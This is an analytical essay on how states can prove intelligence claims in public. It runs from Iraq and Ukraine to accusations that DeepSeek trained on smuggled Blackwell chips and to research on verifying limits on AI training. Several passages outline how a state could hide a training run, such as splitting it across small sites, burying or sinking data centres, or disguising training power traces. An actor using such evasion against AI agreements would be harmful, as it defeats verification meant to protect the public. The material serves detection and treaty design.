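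### Telling inspectors where to look

If a government gives inspectors a location and they find a banned weapon there, nobody has to trust the original tip. The inspectors can measure the weapon, take samples and show everyone the results. The source is fairly safe, since the accused country may not know whether the visit was routine. If the inspectors drive straight to one room, though, it will probably guess that someone tipped them off. An article by the Arms Control Association used Iraq to argue that inspections are particularly useful for testing intelligence from satellites and other sources.

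*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes intelligence agencies and inspectorates as complementary. Intelligence agencies are better at detecting the first signs of secret activity. Inspectorates can visit sites to confirm or disprove an allegation, because governments regard them as legitimate.

In November 2002 President Bush ordered US intelligence agencies to give the UN inspectors in Iraq all necessary intelligence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later compared what the inspectors received with the CIA's list of 148 "top suspect" sites, which the agency had chosen from about 550. Some sites appear more than once in the figures below because the CIA suspected they held more than one kind of weapon.

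| Priority | Sites | Agencies offered a file | Information only at the UN's request | Information only in discussions | Nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 37 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Medium | 68 | 25 | 10 | 16 | 17 |
| Low | 54 | 13 | 13 | 5 | 23 |

The agencies also offered files on nine underground sites that had no priority ranking. The "discussions" column lists the weakest form of sharing. Much of that exchange took place before UNMOVIC existed, and the CIA gave the committee dates but no documents showing what anyone had said.

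By the CIA's own figures, it had shared no information on 21 of its 105 high- and medium-priority sites. The committee concluded that officials' public claims to have shared information on all of them were "factually incorrect". Levin thought an honest answer might have strengthened the case for letting the inspections finish, though he admitted he could only speculate about Tenet's motive.

The committee's findings do not suggest that the CIA withheld its best evidence. The agency gave reasons for nearly all the 44 sites on which it had shared nothing, and none of the reasons in the published report was that sharing would expose a source. For 17 of the sites, it said that the inspectors already knew the place well and that it had nothing new to tell them. Another site was a graveyard, where the CIA assumed that inspectors would not want to dig up bodies. Another was in a large presidential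 compound, but the CIA did not know exactly where. The committee found the agency's choices subjective, inconsistent and poorly documented, but also found that the agency had fulfilled the policy's intent.

The main problem was that the agencies had little good intelligence to share. In a July 2003 letter, which Levin put on the record, the CIA wrote, "We did not have and we never claimed to have, smoking-gun information". Five months earlier, Powell had told the Security Council that there could be "no doubt" about Iraq's biological weapons. If a government is sure that weapons exist but can't tell inspectors where to find even one, both it and others should be less confident that the weapons exist.

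Inspectors also need time to use what they receive. Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, but the agencies offered the first files from their list on 31 December and the first high-priority ones on 6 January. By 3 February, two days before Powell spoke, they had handed over 52 of the 67 files they would eventually provide. Later that month, UNMOVIC's head of intelligence asked the Americans to stop sending sites to inspect because the inspectors in Iraq were overwhelmed. UN officials said inspectors still had leads from other governments to check when the inspections ended.

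The CIA had also withheld some information until inspectors were ready to act on it. It had circumstantial evidence that Iraq had penetrated the inspection process and knew about some visits in advance. Blix had seen no convincing evidence of this, so the two sides could still disagree about what an empty site meant, as they had over Taji.

### The risk to inspectors

An inspectorate that works closely with intelligence agencies may lose the legitimacy that makes it useful. UNSCOM, which inspected Iraq until 1998, had this problem. A former UNSCOM inspector wrote on ZNetwork that the CIA had set up a "gateway" in Bahrain with help from the British, Canadian and Australian services. Only the United States and those three countries could get intelligence support through it, which caused friction within the inspection teams and concern about American influence over a UN operation.

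A more serious accusation followed in January 1999. The Washington Post reported that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped collect eavesdropping intelligence, which the United States used in efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. The Institute for Public Accuracy reproduced the passage along with a denial by UNSCOM's former head, Richard Butler: "Are we spies? Absolutely not." After 1999 Iraq could cite American newspapers when it called inspectors spies, although a government with something to hide will make that accusation in any case.

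Acton accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both agencies and inspectorates, but he considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements and thinks governments should make it more common and less controversial. An inspectorate can lower its own risk by accepting tips from many countries and sharing nothing in return except its public findings. UNMOVIC had made some progress in getting intelligence from more countries. It estimated that 60% of its intelligence came from the United States and most of the rest from other governments.

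### Giving the evidence to a body that keeps secrets

A government can also give its intelligence to an international organisation and let the organisation announce a conclusion. Carnegie and Carson argue that such organisations, which political scientists usually value for spreading information among their members, should guard sensitive information more like bank vaults. The organisation's experts compare the evidence with information from elsewhere, and it publishes its findings without the details that would expose a source.

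Sharing evidence confidentially with an organisation eases the disclosure dilemma by making a government less likely to lose its source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposing a violator is worth 8 to a government, but publishing the evidence would lose it a source worth 15. The government will not publish. If it can share the evidence with an organisation that has a 20% chance of leaking the secret to the target, the expected loss falls to 0.2 × 15, or 3. Sharing is then worthwhile, assuming that the organisation's verdict does as much good as publication would. It remains worthwhile for any risk of a leak below 8/15, or about 53%, so the organisation does not have to keep secrets perfectly.

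At first the United States supported and funded the tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia but refused to share intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. The tribunal then introduced more closed hearings and a procedure for using intelligence as a lead to other evidence. American officials began to share more intelligence, which helped prosecutors indict the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević.

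*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tested the argument in the case of nuclear weapons. The IAEA once relied mainly on what its own inspectors found. After the 1991 Gulf War, it began to use more outside information, including intelligence from member states, and became better able to protect what it received. The paper used new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and analysed every known case of a country seeking nuclear weapons. It compared the periods before and after the change and concluded that better protection had led governments to share more intelligence and had reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

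The first result is easier to accept than the second. The IAEA changed its practices just as the Cold War was ending, which Carnegie and Carson discuss in their book as a rival explanation. The discovery of Iraq's large secret programme in 1991 had also given governments a new reason to help the agency. Either event could have increased sharing, although governments were unlikely to give valuable secrets to an agency they expected to leak them. The number of suspected facilities depends on even more factors, including how many countries wanted nuclear weapons, and it excludes any facility that nobody suspected.

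Al-Kibar fits the theory poorly. By 2007 the IAEA had been receiving intelligence for more than a decade, but the United States told it nothing about the reactor until April 2008, mainly for fear of provoking a war and, by one account, because Israel controlled the release. An agency's ability to protect secrets does not help a government that thinks even a small chance of a leak is too dangerous, or that needs another country's permission to share.

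Protection may also be weakest against the most capable targets. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members still used those systems because most countries could not break in. A government whose evidence concerned one of those few states would have less reason to rely on them.

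The organisation's reputation is at risk too, because it vouches for evidence it cannot show. According to a Carnegie Endowment article (2012), the IAEA compares what governments tell it with the accused country's own declaration, trade data and other sources. That year the Associated Press reported a leaked graph as a sign that Iran was working on a bomb. Another Carnegie Endowment article warned that the IAEA's technical and political credibility would suffer badly if it did not vet and handle such material carefully. Carnegie and Carson think a record of rejecting bad evidence helps, and the IAEA had already rejected the forged Niger letters.

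### The leverage of those who supply the secrets

Governments decide what to give an international organisation, and nobody else knows what they have kept. France, for example, could hand over evidence against one Serbian leader and withhold evidence against another. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to inform on their rivals and protect their friends. They compare sensitive information to a tap that a well-informed state can turn on and off to influence who comes under scrutiny.

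An organisation can therefore be honest about every case it investigates and still be unfair in its choice of cases. It could reduce the problem by collecting intelligence itself, but governments rarely allow this, partly because they fear that it would spy on them. It also can't publish everything it receives to prove that it is even-handed, because governments would then stop sharing. Russia has expressed concerns about the IAEA's methods, and *The Plan for IAEA Safeguards* (Hibbs, 2012) urged supporters of the agency's newer approach to resolve them.

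The evidence may still be true. A rival may have a selfish reason for reporting a real reactor, and the agency's experts can check the photographs. But if no state complains about a country, the reason may be only that the country has powerful allies.

### Publishing conclusions: Ukraine, 2021–22

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and Britain repeatedly made public claims about Russian plans but showed very little of the intelligence behind them. Jones writes that President Biden hoped to deter the invasion. His administration also wanted to counter Russian disinformation, unite NATO and reassure its eastern members.

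The United States tried private warnings first. In October 2021 Biden shared some of the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France and Germany at a summit in Rome. TurDef's *The US warned allies about Russian attack on Ukraine* reports that his director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, briefed NATO's governing council in mid-November. CIA director William Burns went to Moscow and told Vladimir Putin by telephone that Washington believed he was preparing to invade. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Putin ignored the warning and complained about an American warship in the Black Sea.

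Britain accepted the American assessment, but France and Germany were less convinced that an invasion was imminent, even though *Secret intelligence has unusually public role in Ukraine war* (Israel Hayom, 2022) reports that they seemed to have similar military intelligence. Until December, they blocked NATO from starting early crisis planning. Germany also held up a NATO arrangement for helping Ukraine obtain certain military equipment.

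Iraq was one reason for their doubts. According to a passage from The Washington Post's 2022 account, reposted by a user on Seenthis, Paris and Berlin remembered how emphatic the Americans had been about Iraqi weapons. Some officials also thought Washington had recently overestimated how long Afghanistan's government would survive. Powell's speech still made a true warning harder to believe almost 19 years later.

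Ukraine's government was sceptical too, although it had the most to lose. Its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, recalled an American official telling his delegation to start digging trenches because a large-scale attack was coming. "We asked for details; there were none," he said. Ukrainian leaders also disliked how public the American warnings were becoming.

Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, confirming the main American prediction. Anyone could now see that the Americans had understood Russian intentions better than the French or the Germans had. The claim about a fake Russian video was harder to settle. Harrington pointed out that if no video appeared, the intelligence might have been wrong, or Russia might have dropped the plan because the Americans had exposed it. A government that publishes a plan in order to stop it may lose the best evidence that the plan existed.

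The warnings did not deter Putin, but *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (Riemer, 2022) argued a month into the war that they had helped establish Russia as the aggressor and build a united front against it. *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* (Huminski, 2023) also credits selected disclosures with helping NATO stay united. This is plausible, but the invasion was a powerful reason to unite, and nobody can observe how Europe would have reacted without the warnings. The clearer benefit was time. The War on the Rocks article said the warnings had given Western countries a chance to equip and train Ukrainian forces.

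An accurate warning may achieve little if its audience does not act on it. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner argue in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* that intelligence becomes a real advantage only when its recipients value and use it. Biden was convinced and changed his policy, while France and Germany were slower to respond despite months of private briefings.

Jones doubts that such disclosures will become routine, given the risk to sources, though he expects governments to keep using them in some crises. They also suited this crisis unusually well, because Washington predicted a huge public event within a few months and sceptics could wait to see whether it was right. Waiting may never settle a claim about a hidden weapons programme, and a government that wants preventive action usually argues that waiting is too dangerous. Such a government can still make smaller predictions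 that others can test quickly, such as what inspectors will find in the soil at a particular site.

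## What could a state show the public about illicit AI training?

No binding international agreement limits the training of AI models, so no state can yet catch another breaking one. Research on verifying such limits concerns agreements that governments might reach later. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), for example, examines whether a state could evade such an agreement by hiding computers under the sea.

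The closest real accusations concern US export controls, which bar Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its most advanced chips to China. The controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", as the fund manager Stephen Wu put it in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). A Chinese company can therefore rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre and operate them lawfully from Shenzhen.

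To prove a breach of export controls, a state has to show which chips someone used and how they reached China. If the rule were instead a limit on the size of training runs, the state would have to show how much computing took place and that it was for training, and the type and location of the chips would matter much less.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting violations by how much cooperation they need. Five depend on either access to the suspected country's buildings or rules about how companies design chips. The other five are national technical means, which a state can use without the other's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. A state making a public accusation will often have only these five, because a government hiding a training run is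 unlikely to let inspectors in. The list omits the finished model, which has so far provided the best public evidence in a real case.

### How large a hidden training run would be

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). By Wasil and colleagues' figures, that is about ten times what it took to train the most powerful models of 2024. Suppose also that a cheating state wants to finish such a run in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. As round figures, assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment.

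- Operations per chip: 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21
- Chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000
- Power: 32,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 megawatts (MW)

A single site drawing 45 MW would be hard to hide completely, but it would not be the only large data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) quotes a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, which it says is probably an undercount because it misses some corporate and Chinese sites.

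The state could also make the run less conspicuous. Extending it to 180 days would halve the chips and power needed. The state could also divide the work between sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. Seven such groups would be enough here, each drawing 7 MW. There are an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, so an analyst would have many more candidates to examine. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that smaller clusters could be confused with large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, which also draw power around the clock.

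### Buildings, power and cooling

Satellite photographs can show a data centre under construction, along with its cooling units and electricity supply. Infrared images can show that it is in use, since the chips run constantly and keep the building within a narrow range of temperatures all day. But Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not even distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings, though the cooling might help with the latter.

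Even if everyone agreed that a building was full of AI chips, images would not show whether the chips were training a new model or running finished ones for customers. Both activities use electricity and give off heat. Customers' demand may rise and fall with the time of day, but an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to tell what work a chip is doing from its power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise that work.

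Energy figures can at least bound how much computing took place. In the example, 45 MW for 90 days comes to about 97 gigawatt-hours. An analyst who knew the type of chip could estimate from that figure that the chips had performed 10^26 operations. But if the chips were half as efficient as assumed, the same electricity would have powered only 5 × 10^25 operations, well within the limit. The accuser may also be unable to publish its figures. Wasil and colleagues mention obtaining data from the electricity grid through espionage, and publishing a table of one building's hourly consumption would show the target where to look for the leak.

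A state could try to hide illicit training by putting its computers underground, releasing their heat into a lake or the sea, or building the data centre inside a power station, where its electricity use would attract less notice. It is still unclear whether anyone could train a leading model in an underwater data centre. Sensors that detect physical traces such as vibration can help with underground sites, but *How to Catch a GPU* describes this kind of intelligence as a way to confirm suspicions rather than to search for sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise finds satellite images most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

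Photographs from inside a data center would help less than they did at al-Kibar, because a row of servers looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering users' questions. The photographs might show what kind of chips the servers contained, which would matter more under export controls than under a limit on training.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track both chips and data centres, but they expect chips to be the more reliable target. Secret data centres may be difficult to find, and advances in distributed training will let many scattered buildings work as one. Chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate, and they come from a narrow supply chain that governments can monitor.

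Their argument is convincing for an agreement that starts with a count of existing chips and tracks new ones from the factory. It is less helpful to a government that has to persuade the public after chips have gone missing. If 32,000 chips disappeared from the records, they would be enough for the training run in the example, but they might equally be in a warehouse or in the servers of a hundred small companies.

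Anyone can look up customs statistics, which is a great advantage in public evidence, but a gap between two countries' figures does not by itself prove smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. They attribute much of this gap to bookkeeping. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sends the server first, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that the United States does not restrict.

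Their better evidence is that servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which they consider too much for anything but AI equipment. This is a good reason to think that AI servers reach China indirectly, but not that all of them are illegal. In 2026 Washington began to permit some sales to China of the H200, an older and less powerful Nvidia chip. Few may have gone through, because American conditions complicated approvals and Beijing was reportedly hesitant to buy.

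SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips totaling more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, about 33 times the power needed for the example. The firm sells its detailed data to subscribers, so the public can check the trade figures more easily than this estimate.

Financial and purchase records can identify the buyer. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) used procurement records in this way. But a university may want the chips for weather forecasting rather than illicit AI training. A careful buyer can also use shell companies or a foreign subsidiary. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials worried that a gap in their own rules had let Chinese firms acquire Nvidia's newest chips through overseas subsidiaries. If so, some of those firms may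 have broken no rule.

### Intercepts and insiders

An engineer who worked on a secret training run could explain its size and purpose, which no satellite image can show. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments protect and reward such people, and mention an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Local residents and contractors might also notice signs of a secret run. Rewards also attract people with invented stories, a drawback the paper does not dwell on, and Curveball's stories were detailed enough to turn into diagrams.

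An intercepted message may be ambiguous. "The big run has finished" could refer to a permitted model, and "the new cluster" could be one the company rents in another country. A more specific message would be less ambiguous, but publishing it would make it easier for the company to work out who sent it. Wasil and colleagues expect cheats to keep their organisations small, which would leave fewer suspects.

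A government could also cite companies' job advertisements without endangering anyone. *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses them to study which chips Chinese laboratories use. In one advertisement, the company Z.ai boasted that it had trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese laboratories often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the first and largest stage of training a big model. The advertisements therefore make it more likely that a large new Chinese model depended on foreign chips, but those could be older Nvidia chips or rented ones.

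### The accusation against DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models rivalled some of the best American ones in early 2025. That December, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's newest chips at the time. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed unnamed sources' claim that somebody installed the chips in data centres in countries where they were legal, waited until the server makers had inspected them, then took them apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia said that it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek did not comment.

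On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably in the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips.

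Nvidia declined to comment on the accusation, and DeepSeek and the US Commerce Department did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" but did not deny that DeepSeek had the chips.

The official's statement matched The Information's report, but outsiders could not tell whether the two were independent. The official might have had an intercept or a satellite image, or might have heard the same story from The Information's sources.

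The official also said that the new model had probably relied on distillation, which means training one model with the help of another, usually on the other's answers. American companies had already made this complaint. OpenAI had told a congressional committee about two weeks earlier that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work, according to the Alliance for American Manufacturing, an advocacy group. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies hours before. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reported that Google had complained too.

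The distillation claim is about data, so it would not show that anyone had smuggled a chip. The companies making the claim compete with DeepSeek, and they hold the best evidence, which is their own records of who used their models. Outsiders can only look for resemblances between models. AInauten's *A New Trick Reveals AI Models’ Inner Thoughts* describes researchers who extracted traces of American models' reasoning and thought these indicated that some Chinese models had learned from the American ones. But the web now contains a lot of text written by American models, so a developer could train on some of it without meaning to copy anyone.

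### Evidence in the published model

DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April 2026 and published its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. In November a small research group, Unemployment Labs, found signs in the weights that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Blackwell chips. Its method, described in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, relies on a detail of how training begins.

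Before training, a program fills the weights with random-looking numbers determined entirely by a starting value, called a seed. The chip divides this work among parallel threads, 2,048 for each of its processor cores. The relevant versions of Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation, have 132 cores and so use 270,336 threads. The Blackwells have 148 or 152 cores and so use 303,104 or 311,296. The first thread fills the first position and then skips one position for each of the other threads, so its second number goes into position 270,337 on a Hopper and position 303,105 on a 148-core Blackwell. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement of numbers on each kind of chip.

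Training changes most of these numbers, but a few barely move, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data. Many others keep a faint statistical relation to their starting values. The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement to find the one that best matched what remained of those values. They measured each match in sigma, which is how far a result lies from ordinary random variation. With so many attempts, they expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma. The strongest matches for six recent Chinese models, including both versions of V4, ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

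They also checked the method against 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right each time. It matched DeepSeek's earlier V3 to Hopper rather than Blackwell chips, and did the same for the newest models they could read from Alibaba and Tencent.

The same arrangements could also have come from a chip made by AMD, another American company, if somebody had configured it in an unusual way. According to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), the researchers checked this by finding 377 values in the smaller version of V4 for which Nvidia and AMD chips would give slightly different results. The published weights matched Nvidia in 363 of them and AMD in none. The same test was inconclusive for the larger version, although the researchers think AMD is very unlikely there. AMD's chip also needs an American licence for export to China.

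DeepSeek published the weights itself, so it could hardly accuse an American agency of forging them, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can repeat the analysis. No exhibit in Powell's speech had both advantages. But the method identifies only the chip that generated the model's starting weights. DeepSeek could have generated them on one machine and trained the model on others, though it is hard to see why a company with no other use for Blackwells would have had one. The weights also don't show where the chip was or who owned it.

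The official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove such signs. If it tried, it missed the one that outsiders found. Had they found nothing, the official could have said that DeepSeek had removed the signs, much as Powell explained the empty bunkers at Taji.

Unemployment Labs estimates that the larger version of V4 needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, within a range of 750 to 6,000. Owen notes that the researchers are not confident in these estimates, though the same method gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 2,500 chips would draw 3.5 MW and 6,000 would draw about 8 MW. Someone searching satellite images only for sites as large as 45 MW could have missed this training run.

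The method may not work for long. A developer that has read the report can create its starting numbers on an old chip and then move to new ones. The method also requires a model's weights to be published, and many companies keep theirs secret. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to infer from a model's answers which chip is producing them, but the model may have been trained on a different kind. A developer's silence about its hardware is not suspicious in itself, since Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site.

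### Arrests and Senate testimony

Criminal cases can bring out evidence that governments would otherwise keep secret, because prosecutors have to present it to a court and defendants can challenge it. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) recounts that federal agents arrested two Chinese nationals in California in August 2025. The Justice Department accused them of smuggling Nvidia-type processors worth tens of millions of dollars. The arrests came before the accusation against DeepSeek. A conviction would show that somebody had exported chips illegally, but to connect the chips to V4, prosecutors would also have to trace them to the machines that trained it.

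Nvidia had thought the report about DeepSeek far-fetched, but a year later, on 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first acknowledgement that advanced chips had been smuggled to China.

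Huang had reasons not to say this, since he wants to sell more chips to China and senators were considering stricter controls. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of having lied repeatedly to justify those sales, but even someone who agrees with her can give some weight to an admission that hurts the speaker. Still, he stated only a belief about smuggling in general. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by one specific suspect, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, and that the Justice Department was also investigating.

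The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned another route in his opening statement, citing reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Scott called both this and smuggling unacceptable, but a government that wants to prove a breach of the law has to distinguish between them.

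### Which parts of the claim outsiders could test

| What the official said or implied | What outsiders could examine | What they have learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwells | The published weights | The starting numbers match Blackwells, which supports the claim without proving it |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | Satellite images and local building records | These could confirm a data centre, but not which chips it held |
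| The chips reached China despite the export ban | Trade statistics, company records, court evidence | Trade figures and Huang's testimony point to smuggling in general, not to DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek would remove signs of American chips | The published weights | At least one sign remained |
| The model relied on American models' answers | Comparisons between models' outputs | Resemblances are suggestive; American companies hold the better records |

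The chips' location matters most legally, but it is also the hardest detail for outsiders to check. The United States requires a licence to export Blackwell chips to China, and Unemployment Labs knew of no report that it had granted one. If the chips were in Inner Mongolia, somebody had almost certainly broken the export rules, but if they were in Malaysia, DeepSeek might have rented them lawfully.

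In the summer of 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation against another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, saying it had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Unemployment Labs found the Blackwell pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K3 as well. The fingerprint therefore does little to show whether the chips were inside or outside China.

The American government could have published the coordinates of the building in Inner Mongolia, and anyone could have bought a picture of it. The picture would probably have shown a data centre, and DeepSeek might have had no reason to deny owning it. Serial numbers would have been more useful, if Nvidia could trace them to a buyer in a third country. But the smugglers might also have learned from them which shipment the Americans had followed, or which of the few people with access to the machines had copied the numbers.

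## How could an accusation about AI training be checked?

A government with a secret tip about illicit AI training could give it in confidence to an international verification body instead of publishing it, as states already do with the IAEA. That body could then look for its own evidence. No such body exists for AI, but researchers have designed most of the checks it would need and tested several on real chips.

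### From a tip to a finding

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests what a verifier should do with ambiguous evidence. It could first ask for clarification, then concentrate its checks on one site, then demand more intrusive checks than usual. In an extreme case it could ask the accused state to switch off some computers while it investigates. If the process starts with a secret tip, it could run like this:

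1. The accuser tells the verifier where and when it thinks the training took place, and as much as it can about how it knows.
2. The verifier asks the accused state what the site was doing on those dates, without mentioning the tip.
3. The verifier demands records or sends inspectors to test the answer.
4. The verifier publishes what the test found, in a form that makes sense to someone who has never heard of the tip.

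The second step is useful even if the accused state's answer is false, because it commits the state to an account that others can test. In the last step, a verifier could leave the tip out of its published reasoning to avoid a problem with the IAEA's 2011 finding on al-Kibar. That finding combined the agency's own samples with American intelligence, so outsiders could not tell how much each had contributed.

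A verifier that asks questions only when it has a tip reveals that it has a source every time it asks. If it already tests random sites every week, one more test reveals much less. The RAND paper suggests temporarily raising the rate of random checks at a suspect site, which the operator might take for chance. This works only if the agreement lets the verifier choose some of its targets, because it could not act on a tip if the two sides drew every sample by lot.

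### Records that nobody can rewrite

A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and even a small change to the file produces a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint. An operator can therefore send a verifier fingerprints of its records every day without revealing the records. If the verifier later asks for the file behind one fingerprint, the operator cannot substitute a different file.

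An operator could still fingerprint only its innocent files. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that would fingerprint everything on the wires between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would also overwrite the parts of network messages that could hide data. Simple glass splitters would send the operator a copy of each fingerprint, so the operator could confirm that the device was not leaking anything else. Nobody has built the gateway yet. The paper estimates that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

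The gateway would not detect a training run that stayed inside the building, but the operator would eventually want to get the finished model out. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya thinks that defenders could keep secret transmissions by radio or power line below roughly a kilobit per second. At that speed, exporting the model would take about 127 years. The design also needs guards at the doors, because someone could carry the model out on a disk in an afternoon.

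### Recomputing a random sample

The verifier does not need to check every record. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier tests n of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 tests give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. This chance doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so a huge site need not require more tests than a small one. The calculation assumes that testing a false record always reveals it.

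The verifier can test a record of a model answering a user by running the same model on the same question and comparing the answers. Until recently it could expect only an approximate match, because chips round off their sums and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers. A cheating operator could hide information in the small differences that the verifier tolerated. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, June 2026) showed that software can reproduce the original answer exactly, even on a different type of Nvidia chip. The operator has to record some details, such as the software versions and how many requests the chip was handling at once, but does not have to slow down its work. The rounding errors are then useful evidence of which hardware and software the operator really used. The program is a proof of concept, and nobody has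 yet made it fast.

A verifier can test a declared training run in a similar way. The operator saves snapshots of the model as it learns, and the verifier repeats the training between two neighbouring snapshots. The check matters if a state declares a permitted run to hide a forbidden one. A dishonest operator might splice together records of different runs, or submit training code that copies in weights prepared beforehand. The RAND paper lists defences, such as making the operator start from verifiably random numbers and use the data in a random order, but says researchers have tested them only a little.

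### Signed statements and power meters

Some AI chips can already produce a signed record identifying the chip and the program it has run, a feature called attestation. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have released or announced chips with confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic.

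Rival states would have good reason to distrust these statements. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the technology, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

Physical measurements are harder to fake. When a model answers a question, data passes through it in one direction. Training adds a backward pass and then a weight update that briefly lowers the chip's power use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. Their program distinguished training, answering and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

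They then tried to disguise training in four ways, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. When tested on each disguise after being trained on the others, the program still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught between 48% and 88% of runs that used the fourth, which mixed small updates to part of a model with ordinary answers. An extra rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98%. These results are impressive for one chip on a bench, but a data centre may have 100,000 chips of several kinds.

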